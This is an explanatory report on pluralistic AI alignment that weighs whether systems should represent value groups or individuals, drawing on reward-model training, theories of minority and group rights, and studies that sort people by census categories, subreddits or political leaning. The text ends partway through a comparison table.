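# Should Aligned AI Represent Value Groups or Individuals?

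## The choice between representing groups and representing people

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) split this effort into the technical question of how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative question of which values to encode and who has the right to choose them. Since people hold competing moral beliefs, Gabriel saw the central task as finding fair principles that they could endorse despite their disagreement. Pluralistic alignment takes up that task for working systems by designing AI to serve people with differing values instead of assuming that everyone shares one set.

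Any such design needs a unit to represent, which could be the value bloc or the individual person. A value bloc is a set of people whom a system treats as having one set of values and, for some purpose, as a single unit. It might be a religion, a nation, a political camp or a cluster of survey respondents who gave similar answers. If the unit is the individual, a religion or a nation counts only through its members.

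A few companies make this choice for a great many people. OpenAI's products reach more than one billion users a week, according to Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026). Users can adjust some of the behaviour they get, but they start with the default. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to contested prompts, calls defaults "powerful" and accepts that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

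### How a model learns from human judgments

A language model first learns to continue text. It can then write many answers to the same question, good and bad, and its developers have to train it to favour the ones people want. Too much of what people want is tacit for developers to write it down, but people can fairly easily recognise the better of two answers when they see them side by side. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that uses this ability, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks one.

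The developer uses a large number of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score. The usual method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer X to answer Y depends only on the gap between their scores. If X's score exceeds Y's by d, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so equal scores mean even odds and a wide gap means near certainty. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this procedure as the origin of a wider set of training techniques, so more than one reward model shapes how a present-day assistant behaves.

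As Halpern and colleagues point out, the recipe treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That assumption is sensible for a question about arithmetic. It is much less sensible for an example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), in which a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people prefer a reply that draws on the user's faith and others prefer a secular one, though neither side has misread the prompt.

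Such splits are common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets of human comparisons and found that in one, raters clearly disagreed about the better answer in 24 percent of examples, excluding cases where everyone was indifferent or nearly so. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showing each person 20 everyday prompts with four candidate answers, most of which varied along known dimensions of value such as traditional versus secular. Preferences varied widely within every country. Answers from 21 language models given the same prompts in English varied far less and matched only 41 percent of the human preferences.

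When the disagreement among raters is real, fitting a reward model combines their opinions rather than measuring a shared one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a single reward model fitted to the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors follows some implicit aggregation rule, and that there is no reason to call the result society's preferences. The unit in such a pool is the label, not the group or the person, so a rater who judges 500 pairs has ten times the weight of one who judges 50. A developer who wants to do better has to specify whom the system should count, and whether to count them as individuals or as members of groups.

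### One hundred people and two blocs

Suppose 100 people must share one default answer, X or Y, and that they belong to two blocs.

| | Want X | Want Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Bloc B | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Everyone | 63 | 37 | 100 |

Counting people gives X a lead of 63 to 37. If each bloc instead casts one vote for whatever most of its members want, A votes for X and B votes for Y, so the result is a tie. The obvious fix is to weight each vote by the size of its bloc, which gives X a lead of 60 to 40.

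The weighted figure misses the true count by only three, but it records 33 of the 100 people as holding the opposite of their own view. It counts 15 people in bloc A as wanting X when they want Y, and 18 people in bloc B as wanting Y when they want X. These errors run in opposite directions, so they almost cancel in the total. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example in which the errors cancel completely. Two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model predicts 0.2 and 0.8. The model is badly wrong about both groups, but it correctly predicts an even split for the whole population.

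Even when every person is counted, the assistant's answers depend on how hard the developer trains it to raise the reward model's score. A reward model fitted to one comparison from each of the 100 people would score X above Y by about 0.53, the logarithm of 63/37. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, one setting of the penalty for departing from its original behavior leaves it giving X 63 percent of the time. A penalty one fifth as strong raises that to about 93 percent, so the assistant gives Y only about 7 percent of the time, although all 37 people who want Y were counted. Many developers go further and replace a split among raters with the majority's label before fitting the reward model, as Halpern and colleagues note. Developers therefore have to decide both whom to count and how to use the count, and the main forms of pluralistic alignment differ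 on the second decision.

### Three forms of pluralism, each with two possible units

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe three ways a model could be pluralistic, which later surveys still use. An "Overton" pluralistic model, named after the term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable, presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model answers faithfully from a particular outlook when asked to. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the differences with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The Overton model presents the case for expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping things as they are. The steerable model, when told to prioritize people with limited mobility, reasons from that priority. If residents split 50, 30 and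 20 percent over the three positions, the distributional model gives the three answers in those proportions.

These definitions leave open whether an AI should represent groups or individuals. Sorensen and colleagues, for example, include an answer in the range of reasonable ones if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A swath may be a recognised community or just a large number of scattered individuals. Tests of this form of pluralism have used both groups and individuals. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a benchmark of 60 questions in which a judge model rates, from 1 to 5, how well an answer represents each user. The benchmark sorts users into opinion clusters and first averages the ratings within each cluster, so high ratings for the rest of a cluster can hide a low rating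 for one user. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), which studies open-ended writing such as stories, compares a model's output with individual people's responses and needs no predefined categories.

The effect of steering depends on what the designer lets the user or the system specify, which can be a group label or a person's own record of choices. If a model has learned bloc A's majority view and is asked to answer for the bloc, it outputs X, which serves 15 of the 60 members badly. Sorensen and colleagues warned that broad attributes can stereotype the people they stand for or flatten the differences among them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists reward models fitted to single users next to methods that learn a group's preferences from a few examples. Wu and Bodhwani exclude personalisation to single users from their scheme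 because predicting one user well does not show that a system represents disagreement across a population. That is a fair point about what such evidence shows, but it means their classification, which sorts studies by whether they refer to a whole population, a country or a subgroup, has no category for studies that refer to an individual.

Representing groups and representing people come closest together when the goal is to match a distribution. The share of a population that wants X is the sum, over all its groups, of each group's share of the population multiplied by the share of that group that wants X. In the example this is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.45, or 0.63, the same answer as counting people without groups. If each group is given a single view, the sum becomes 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0, or 0.60, and the 33 people who disagree with their group's majority are again misrecorded. A single design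 decision can reduce a system from several views per group to one. The method in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has a language model construct demographic groups, write several perspectives for each and combine them by weight. For comparison, the study also ran a variant with no groups and another with only one perspective per group, which it describes as collapsing each group into "one representative viewpoint".

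The weights also matter. Wu and Bodhwani observe that under equal weighting, splitting one perspective into two can raise its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. If bloc A splits into two halves that both lean toward X, and every bloc gets one vote, the tie becomes a two-to-one victory for X.

### Prediction, counting and authority

So far this report has used "bloc" for several different things that a designer may want from a group. A group can help predict what a member values, serve as a unit of counting, and hold authority over its own members or over the outcome.

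Group labels can help predict individual choices, but how much they help has to be measured. Someone who knows only the overall result for the 100 people should guess X for each of them, and will be right 63 times. Someone who also knows the blocs should guess X for members of A and Y for members of B, and will be right 67 times. The labels add a little information in this case, and may add more or less for real groups. Wu and Bodhwani accept group labels as tools for defining a population and for checking whether a model serves parts of it badly, but reject the assumption that each group has a canonical viewpoint. They also warn that a group found by an algorithm may predict people's choices well without corresponding to any community or stable set of values.

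Predicting opinions accurately does not settle whether to give weight to individuals or to groups. A designer who knew every individual's opinion exactly could still choose to count groups, because counting individuals can leave a minority with nothing. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises this objection to an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic drew up a list of principles for a model from statements that members of the public had voted on. The list kept what a majority supported and left out the values of one opinion group, Group B. Views can also be lost when no groups are defined. For *CoVal* (2026), the OpenAI researchers Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues collected criteria for good answers from about 1,000 participants. On a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another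 called for relevant Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both, but the condensed version, which retains at most four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt, keeps neither. The researchers acknowledge that the condensed set often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

Authority is different again, because it concerns who may decide. A religious council might claim the right to fix what an assistant tells believers about marriage, or a bloc's representatives might hold a veto over a shared default. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) moves in this direction by proposing what it calls "consociation", which would ground the authority to govern AI in representative communities. Less ambitious plans can also give groups authority. OpenAI has raised the possibility of several defaults, each reflecting a different value system, and someone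 would have to write them. If the company drafts them from survey data, groups are used only for prediction and sorting, but if it hands the drafting to people who speak for a tradition, those people gain power over everyone the system assigns to that tradition. Kasirzadeh's *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024) draws a related distinction. It separates the choices developers make, such as which population to ask about its values and how to combine the replies, from what makes those choices legitimate. The projects Kasirzadeh reviewed mostly left the grounds of legitimacy implicit.

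Group membership can help predict what people want without giving the group authority to decide for them. A polling firm may use church attendance to estimate how a district will vote, but this does not entitle a bishop to cast churchgoers' votes. Authority can also exist where prediction fails. Members of a congregation may hold different private opinions about a dietary rule and still agree that their council's ruling binds them. A claim to authority therefore needs separate support, such as the members' consent or a right that belongs to the group, and a survey showing that most of bloc A wants X does not establish either.

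## Arguments for and against giving groups rights of their own

Governments faced a problem like the AI developer's long before language models existed. A state has to run its schools in some language, and not everyone speaks it at home. Since the late 1980s, political philosophers have argued over whether fairness in such decisions requires special rights for cultural minorities, and whether a group can hold a right at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) names Will Kymlicka as the leading theorist in favor of minority rights. Kymlicka tries to derive group rights from premises about individuals.

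### Kymlicka's argument from equality

Kymlicka starts from the idea that being free means choosing how to live, and that people can only choose among options whose point they can see. They get those options from what Kymlicka calls a societal culture, a set of institutions and practices, usually tied to a territory and a shared language, that covers schooling, work, government and the media. It also gives people a secure sense of who they are. On this view, a culture is valuable for what it does for the people who live in it, not in its own right.

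A state cannot avoid supporting some cultures over others. It can do without an official church, but its schools, courts and offices have to use some language, and its public holidays have to fall on some group's feast days. People who grew up with the chosen language have an advantage in school, at work and in politics. Kymlicka therefore thinks "benign neglect", the policy of leaving each culture to thrive or fail without state help, is incoherent.

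Minorities did not choose the resulting disadvantage, since nobody picks the culture of their birth. Kymlicka follows a school of egalitarians who hold people responsible for the results of their choices but not for bad luck in where they start. Members of the majority get secure access to their own culture as a by-product of ordinary politics, while minorities may be outbid for resources and outvoted on policy. Kymlicka therefore concludes that justice requires group-differentiated rights, which a person or group has because of membership in a particular cultural group, and that the majority should share the cost.

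Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, argues that equal individual rights are not enough to protect minorities, using settlement as an example. A government may encourage its citizens to move into a minority's homeland until they outnumber the people already there. The settlers are exercising their right to move freely within the country, and members of the minority keep their rights to vote, speak and associate, but the minority still loses control of its local institutions. Ethnic Russians in the Baltic republics defended their settlement there as free movement within the Soviet Union. The remedies minorities seek include reserved land, long residence requirements before newcomers can vote locally, and public schooling only in the local language. Kymlicka points out that Western majorities restrict immigration to avoid the same loss of control, so they can hardly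 dismiss these demands as hostility to individual freedom.

The theory gives different groups different rights. Indigenous peoples and other nations that a larger state absorbed, often by force, can claim self-government. Immigrants gave up access to their native culture when they decided to move, so they can claim only fairer terms of integration, such as an exemption from motorcycle-helmet laws for Sikhs. Both may sometimes claim special political representation for a limited time. Kukathas (1997) objects in *Multiculturalism as Fairness* that these categories are too rigid. Refugees, the children of migrants, and the Africans whom slave traders took to America did not choose to move. The objection is serious because the whole argument depends on whether people chose their disadvantage.

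Kymlicka also limits what a group may do with its rights. He accepts "external protections", which are meant to shield a group from outsiders' decisions, when they make relations between groups fairer. He rejects "internal restrictions", which limit what a group's own members may do, when they stop members from questioning their traditions. He values culture because it helps people choose, so a right to stop them choosing would defeat the purpose of protecting it. Feminist critics reply that protections and restrictions are hard to separate in practice, because a self-governing group can use its autonomy to adopt membership rules that discriminate against women.

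Unlike value blocs, the groups in this theory need not share values. According to Kymlicka, in a passage that Kukathas quotes, national identity suits liberal politics because it "does not rest on shared values". French-speaking Quebeckers share a language even though they disagree about religion, markets and marriage. A cluster of survey respondents with similar answers has opinions in common, but its members may not share a language or any institutions. The argument therefore fits speakers of a minority language much better than it fits a political camp.

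### Recognition and historical injustice

In *The Politics of Recognition*, Taylor argues that recognition is a "vital human need" and more than a courtesy, because our identity depends on how others respond to us. We work out who we are in dialogue with people who matter to us, and we continue that dialogue in our heads after they are gone. A contemptuous picture of a group can therefore damage the people in it, who may come to believe it. Taylor cites the feminist argument that some women absorbed a picture of their own inferiority so thoroughly that they could not use new opportunities when the outward obstacles fell.

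Taylor's main example is Quebec, where laws kept French-speaking and immigrant parents from sending their children to English-language schools, required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and banned commercial signs in other languages. Taylor thinks these laws aim to ensure that there are French speakers in future generations, so defending some of them as a way to keep French available to anyone who wants it, much as a city preserves its parks, misses their purpose. Such policies "actively seek to create members of the community", which goes beyond serving people who already exist. Taylor would let a collective goal like this outweigh lesser freedoms, such as the choice of language on a shop sign, but never fundamental ones, such as free speech or due process.

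This justifies more than Kymlicka's argument does. A law that stops French-speaking parents from sending their children to English schools limits the group's own members, so it looks much more like an internal restriction than a protection against outsiders. Taylor acknowledges that Quebec is not neutral between people who want to keep their ancestors' culture and people who would rather leave it behind. Anyone who finds this unacceptable will probably reject the argument, since people who would rather leave bear burdens for a future community they may not want.

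Taylor is more cautious about the worth of cultures. He argues that we should start by presuming that another culture has something of value to teach us, but that nobody can demand a favourable judgment before anyone has studied it, and that praise given on demand is condescending. The presumption covers only cultures that have "animated whole societies" for a considerable time. Taylor deliberately excludes partial milieus within a society, and this would seem to rule out most political camps and opinion clusters.

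Another argument for group rights rests on historical injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of indigenous sovereignty point out that states denied indigenous peoples equal sovereign status, took their land and destroyed their cultural practices. On this argument, that history puts the state's authority over these peoples in doubt and gives them a claim to govern themselves, regardless of how much their culture now contributes to anyone's identity or self-respect. Jeff Spinner-Halev argues that past oppression also limits intervention, so that a state cannot simply force a group it has oppressed to stop discriminating against women. Glen Coulthard, writing from a postcolonial standpoint, doubts that recognition is the right remedy, because the colonial state still decides what to concede. The historical argument is strong for groups that have suffered such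 injustice, but it does not support rights for other groups.

### Whose right is a group right?

Kymlicka's group-differentiated rights can belong to individuals rather than groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* gives the example of an indigenous minority's unique right to fish in certain waters. If each member can exercise that right alone, it is an individual right that depends on membership. But only the group can hold a right of self-government, because no member can govern the group alone.

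The philosopher Peter Jones distinguished corporate group rights, which belong to a group as an entity with its own moral standing, from collective group rights, which individuals hold jointly and which rest only on their moral standing.

Defenders of corporate rights have to show that a group can have standing. Peter French contrasts people waiting at a bus stop, who are just a collection, with a university faculty or a business corporation, which has offices, rules and decision procedures and stays the same body as people come and go. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can form beliefs, act on them and honour obligations, and that this makes it a person for moral purposes, though one with fewer rights than a human being. A church could pass these tests, but an ethnic group with no shared decision procedure could not. Some philosophers require only that the group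 have interests of its own. Sceptics answer that only individuals literally reason, and that a group has no value apart from the lives of the people in it.

The collective conception avoids that dispute. Joseph Raz, its most influential exponent, sets three conditions for a collective right:

- Some interest of human beings justifies placing other people under a duty.
- The interest is in a public good, people have it because they belong to a group, and the good itself is what they can claim.
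- No single member's interest in the good is enough to justify the duty.

The encyclopedia applies this to a city whose heavy traffic endangers people on foot. A network of walkways would let them move around safely, but one pedestrian's interest cannot oblige the city to build it. The interests of all the pedestrians together might. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the walkways cost $600,000 and each pedestrian's safety justifies spending $50. One pedestrian falls hopelessly short, 12,000 are just enough, and 20,000 justify up to $1 million. These people have no leaders, no common culture and no shared outlook on life. They form a right-holding group only because they share an interest in walking safely. (Raz's wording suggests that people must belong to a group before they can have the relevant interest, and the encyclopedia uses the pedestrians to question whether that is necessary.)

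A right that people hold jointly cannot be a right against those same people. *Group rights and shared interests* sets out Jones's argument for this. Suppose bloc A from the earlier example, in which 45 members want answer X and 15 want Y, claims a right that all its members accept X. If all 60 hold this right jointly, each member holds a right against a group that includes themselves, and on the usual assumption nobody can hold a right against themselves. If only the 45 hold it, it is a right of some members against others, not a right of the bloc. The claim makes sense only if bloc A is an entity separate from its 60 members, which is the corporate conception. Kymlicka rejects internal restrictions because they damage freedom, but on the collective conception they are incoherent as group rights.

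The worry is about groups that people enter by birth, or because others classify them as members, and cannot easily leave. Clubs, parties and churches also make decisions that bind their members, but people who join them can be taken to accept this.

*Group rights and shared interests* also argues that the collective conception fails even for rights against outsiders. Sharing an interest does not make the interest weightier, just as an orchestra whose players all play one note produces only a louder note. Sharing does mean there is more of the same interest to protect, which may well justify a duty to build walkways or cycle paths. But that duty could correspond to many individual rights instead of one joint right, as most people would say of clean air. And if the right needed every member's contribution, it would disappear when one cyclist moved away.

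The encyclopedia's answer to the problem of changing membership is that a group's composition can shift without much practical effect as long as the interest continues. In the numerical example, the duty to build remains even if several thousand pedestrians leave the group. This leaves open whether 20,000 people hold one right together or 20,000 rights separately. That question matters less than it might seem for deciding what a bloc may demand, because under either description the duty falls on outsiders and the bloc gains no power over its own members.

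Some goods are harder to describe in purely individual terms. Denise Réaume calls a good participatory if people can enjoy it only by taking part in it with others, as with a friendship, a team game or a living language. She argues that only a group can have a right to such a good. She infers that outsiders should not interfere with a minority's language and perhaps should help to sustain it, but not that the minority may compel its reluctant members to speak it. *Group rights and shared interests* replies that outsiders cannot supply the participation itself, but they can supply money, schools and legal provisions, and individuals can have rights to a share of those.

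### Objections from Waldron, Barry and Kukathas

Jeremy Waldron denies that people need a culture of their own in Kymlicka's sense. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, he warns that real communities "do not come ready-packaged" and argues that people need cultural materials but can take them from anywhere. Americans, for example, draw on the Bible, Roman mythology and the Grimms' fairy tales without living inside any single culture that contains all three. Protecting a culture also risks favouring one supposedly pure version of it and making it less able to adapt. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* adds that people can fully evaluate their own values only by comparing them with those of other cultures, so secure access to one's own culture would not be enough for freedom even on Kymlicka's terms.

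Kymlicka replies that options may come from many places but become meaningful only once they enter a particular society's shared vocabulary. English has borrowed thousands of words from French, and the two are still separate languages. He wants a culture's members to be able to continue their practices for as long as they want to, which does not require freezing the culture. The reply is convincing about languages, which have fairly definite communities of speakers, schools and newspapers, but much less convincing about moral outlooks. A person can be religious, in favour of free markets and opposed to the death penalty, and no institution marks off the people who hold all three views.

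Brian Barry disputes the premise about disadvantage. He argues that equality requires everyone to have a reasonable range of opportunities under the same rules. In his view, a physical disability can remove an opportunity, while a belief only affects whether someone is willing to take it. He thinks people should bear the consequences of their own beliefs, as members of the majority do.

Defenders of minority rights answer that an opportunity is worth little to people who must give up too much to take it. Their standard example is Simcha Goldman, a US Air Force officer and ordained rabbi whose case reached the Supreme Court in 1986 because the dress rules did not let him wear a yarmulke. Goldman's faith required him to cover his head but did not rule out a military career, and the burden arose only because the state's rule conflicted with the religious one. Peter Jones distinguishes burdens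 like this, which the state has helped to create, from those that believers must bear themselves, such as fasting and prayer.

That answer works well when a rule reflects the majority's habits, as with a working week that leaves Sundays free. Barry's position is stronger when a rule's purpose doesn't depend on anyone's customs. A helmet law, for example, protects riders of every faith, so a Sikh who asks for an exemption cannot say that the law was designed around another religion.

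Chandran Kukathas goes further than Barry and denies that there are group rights. He argues that individuals have the right to form and leave associations, and that cultural communities are associations of this kind. The state should keep the peace but neither help cultures nor reform them, a policy he calls the "politics of indifference". A serious drawback, which Kukathas concedes, is that the state would tolerate communities that leave children illiterate or deny them conventional medical care. Kymlicka's settlement case is also a problem for this view, because there individuals destroy a minority's control of its institutions just by moving house and voting.

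Kukathas treats groups and individuals differently on the grounds that groups lack the coherence over time, the political independence and the indivisibility that individuals have. *Whose Rights?* argues that individuals lack them too. One of its examples is Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Critics use the theorem to show that a group has no coherent will, but it applies just as well to one person who has to combine conflicting motives into a single ranking. This similarity between groups and individuals weakens the case for rights that only individuals can hold, but it is not a reason to give rights to any particular group.

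### Carrying the arguments over to AI

These philosophers were all writing about states and peoples, so their arguments apply to language models only by analogy, and the analogy is stronger for some premises than for others.

The claim that neutrality is impossible also applies well to AI assistants. An assistant has to reply to a grieving user in some way, and leaving faith out is as much a decision as bringing it in. Developers also have to decide how much effort to spend on each language. A dissatisfied user can switch products far more easily than a citizen can switch countries. But Zhang and colleagues found that different models tend to give much the same answers, so switching may not help much. A person whose first language or customs the models handle poorly is at a disadvantage he or she did not choose, and by Kymlicka's reasoning, that person has a claim to something better.

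It does not follow that the claim has to go through a group. A public school has to teach all its pupils in the same language or languages, and a legislature passes one law for everyone, but a model can easily answer each user differently. In the earlier example, 100 people had to share a single default. Without that requirement, 63 can have X and 37 can have Y, including the 33 whom a vote by blocs would misrecord, and giving some people X takes nothing away from those who get Y. National minorities need self-government because a majority can outvote them on matters that must be settled in common, but much of what an assistant does can be settled separately for each user.

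Some parts of a model still have to be built for many people at once. Adapting a finished model to one person is cheap, but making it competent in a small language requires text, skilled raters and tests, and most of the cost is the same whether ten people use the result or a million. As with the walkways, one speaker can hardly oblige a company to do this work, but 100,000 speakers together might. Their shared interest in being understood is enough, even if they disagree about politics and have appointed no one to speak for them. Developers also have to decide what a model will refuse to do for anyone and how it will treat a new user it has no information about. People compete for a single outcome on those questions, and someone has to decide how to count each person's view.

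Personalisation cannot prevent one of the harms Taylor describes. Members of a minority religion may each have an assistant that treats their faith with respect, while the same model gives everyone else a demeaning picture of them. If Taylor is right about how misrecognition works, that picture injures them whatever their own assistants say. A claim that a developer should correct it is a claim to an external protection, and it is among the best cases for attending to groups as groups. Taylor's argument also limits the correction, because he would find it condescending for a model to declare every culture equally admirable.

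Cultural survival is a harder case. An assistant with excellent French keeps the language available to anyone who chooses it, but Taylor says availability is not enough. A government committed to the survival of French might want assistants in its schools to answer in French even when pupils would prefer English. The authority for such a rule would come from an elected legislature with jurisdiction over those schools. A developer that found a cluster of French speakers in its user data would have no comparable authority to impose it.

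How well a model serves individuals also has little bearing on claims based on historical injustice. An indigenous people might demand control over how a company uses recordings of their language because outsiders have already taken much from them without permission. Giving each member a better chatbot would not meet that demand. Coulthard's warning applies too, since a company that decides for itself which peoples to consult, and about what, keeps the power to stop consulting them.

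The religious council that wants to decide what an assistant tells believers about marriage has the weakest position of all these claimants. It is asking for an internal restriction, which Kymlicka rejects and which cannot be a right of the believers under the collective conception. The council would have to show that the religion is a corporate entity with standing of its own, that the council speaks for it, and that its authority extends to everyone the system has labelled a believer, including people who never joined. If a user instead turns on a setting that follows the council's rulings, that user's consent makes a group right unnecessary.

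## How AI systems sort people into groups

An AI system can label someone a religious believer without asking that person or any congregation. Designers have taken the boundaries between groups from census categories, online forums and the politics of newspapers. They can also use an algorithm to find clusters in people's stated values or votes. These boundaries determine which people the system can represent and whose opinions it treats as theirs.

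### Census categories

*Demographic Pluralism*, a paper by researchers at Amazon, describes a method for estimating how people in a country would answer a survey question that nobody has asked there. The method needs only the question, the name of the country and public population statistics. It always uses age and gender, and a language model selects which of education, religion and ethnicity matter for the question. The program then lists every combination of these attributes, such as women of 65 or over with a university degree and no religion. It estimates each group's share of the population by multiplying the shares for each attribute, which treats the attributes as unrelated. It discards combinations with a share of zero and uses a language model to judge whether each of the others is likely to exist in that country.

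For each remaining group, a language model creates a typical member, with a name and a background, and writes one to three opinions the person might hold. A language model then answers the survey question in that role, once per opinion, and a program records the probability of each answer. The program averages these probabilities within each group and then across groups. One question in one country uses an average of 32 groups and 88 opinions.

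In a worked example in *Demographic Pluralism*, the program kept 29 groups of Belgians for a question about Germany's influence in the European Union. Twelve are Christian, twelve have no religion and four are Muslim. None of the Muslim groups has a university-level education or is 65 or older. The published weights imply that 5.9 percent of Belgians are Muslim and 46 percent have a university-level education, and multiplying these shares gives an estimate that Muslims with that education make up 2.7 percent of the population. The plausibility check removed all of these groups, yet it kept another group with an estimated share of 0.015 percent.

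The program then scales up the remaining groups, so their members' opinions replace those of the missing people. Muslims get 2.5 percent of the weight if groups count by size, but 14 percent if every group counts equally, because they make up four of the 29 groups. The researchers acknowledge that the check can exclude real minority combinations.

They tested the method on surveys from 131 countries. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is zero when predicted and actual shares are identical. For a sense of scale, predicting an 80–20 split when people are evenly divided gives a distance of 0.23 or 0.27, depending on the base of the logarithm. They also removed parts of the method one at a time to see how much each contributed. These are the distances for one of the four language models they tried, with every group counting equally:

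| Version of the method | All topics | Health and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.268 | 0.255 |
| No demographic groups | 0.306 | 0.299 |
| One opinion per group | 0.385 | 0.336 |
| Same attributes for every question | 0.280 | 0.353 |

Demographic groups improved the predictions, but only when the method allowed for disagreement within each group. On the full set of topics, all four models did worse with one opinion per group than with no groups. Results on the health questions were less consistent, and one model did best there with a single opinion per group. Choosing attributes to suit the question mattered most for health, where adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender helped much more than it did on other topics.

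The researchers also compared their groups with real survey respondents of the same age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity, to check that errors were not cancelling out in the national totals. They found matches for 79 percent of the groups. For these groups, writing several opinions instead of one reduced the distance by 30 percent, so the gain held for groups as well as countries.

Giving every group equal weight predicted national opinion slightly better than weighting groups by size. This is odd, since a national result depends on how many people hold each view. The researchers found that the method tended to make larger errors about larger groups, so weighting by size gave more influence to the worse estimates. Equal weighting helps offset this flaw, but that isn't evidence that groups deserve an equal say, and the researchers warn against treating equal weighting as a rule of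 fairness.

### Online communities

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses groups that people formed for themselves, namely subreddits, which are forums on particular subjects on the website Reddit. A language model reads the 50 most upvoted posts in a subreddit and summarises the values and outlook they share. It also reads the top 20 comments in a discussion and describes their tone, how people respond to one another and which positions they take.

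The benchmark contains 12,149 questions from 6,919 subreddits. Each question is a real post, and the possible answers are real comments on it, about four on average. The votes on those comments show which ones the community preferred. Reddit publishes only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, so a score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes. Lin and Wei estimate the two counts from the comment's score and the share of upvotes on the post.

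The study tests 17 language models on four tasks. Each model must pick the answer a community liked best, estimate how support was divided among the answers, identify the community from the pattern of support, and write a reply that would suit that community. Other language models judge the replies.

The best model picked the community's favourite answer 40 percent of the time, while random guessing among the four answers would be right 25 percent of the time. When the models had to estimate how support was divided among all the answers, none put the right answer first more than 35 percent of the time. They were much better at recognising communities. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the right community in 84 percent of cases, and it kept 92 percent of that accuracy when Lin and Wei withheld the pattern of support, so it was apparently relying on topic and wording. Even when given a profile of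 the community, GPT-4o picked the favourite answer only 39 percent of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

A community profile made from popular posts is also biased, because opinions that members regularly vote down will hardly appear in it. The method was less accurate in subreddits with few subscribers than in popular ones, so it works worst for the minorities that a single set of values already serves badly.

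Lin and Wei treat each person as an intersection of several communities. They trained a small model on the subreddit data, and it predicted individuals' survey answers better than a model that received only a description of the person's demographics. In a further test, describing all of a person's group identities gave better predictions than describing any one of them. The most useful single identity depended on the subject. For example, religion was most useful for questions about citizenship, and social status for questions about the role of government.

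### From a model per community to a shared one

An earlier system, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), gives every community its own language model. It uses six copies of a small model, trained on news and social media from the left, centre and right. When a user asks a question, each copy writes a comment, and a larger model uses the comments to answer. To present a range of views, the larger model summarises all six comments. To answer from one perspective, it selects the comment that best fits the label in the request. To match a population, it calculates answer probabilities given each comment and averages them, weighted by, for example, the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents.

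*Modular Pluralism* matched national opinion better than the methods it was compared with, but the improvement was 26 percent for the United States and only 9 percent for Nigeria. The training texts were mostly American and Western. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African culture reduced the remaining gap between the system's answers and opinion in Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7 percent, without worsening the results for unrelated countries. The main advantage of separate models is that a developer can add a missing community without retraining the rest. But someone has to notice that the community is missing and decide whom it includes. *Modular Pluralism* divided cultures by continent, so one model represented both Japan and India.

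A community with its own model also depends on the larger model to pass on its comments. On average, only 51 percent of the comments could be recognised in the final answers, and about a third of the sentences in those answers came from none of the communities.

A year earlier, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, avoided training a separate model for each group by training one small add-on to a language model on the survey answers of many groups. In each round of training, the add-on received some of a group's answers and predicted the rest. It can then make predictions for a new group from 15 or 20 sample answers, with no further training. It beat the next best method by an average of 7 percent in tests on 22 American demographic groups and 8 percent in tests on 14 countries.

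Zhao and colleagues count any collection of people as a group, even a single person. They took 100 people from each of 15 surveys, gave the add-on 12 of each person's answers and had it predict the other 18. It did better than the rival methods on every topic. One of those methods gave the language model a description of the person's income, religion, age and other characteristics. Training a separate model for each person took so much computation that they tried it on only one survey. The add-on therefore made it practical to use a person's own answers in place of a group label.

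Later work has moved further from fixed communities. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) organises viewpoints by role and compares its method with Modular Pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a role may reflect what a situation requires of someone more than what that person values. A nurse might recommend a treatment at work and refuse it at home. The method in *Demographic Pluralism*, which forms new groups for each question, reduced the distance by 8 to 26 percent compared with Modular Pluralism.

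### Who controls the boundaries

These systems give people very different amounts of control over how they appear in the results.

| Method | Who draws the boundary | Can a person see or change it? | Can one person be in several groups? | What happens to someone who fits none? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
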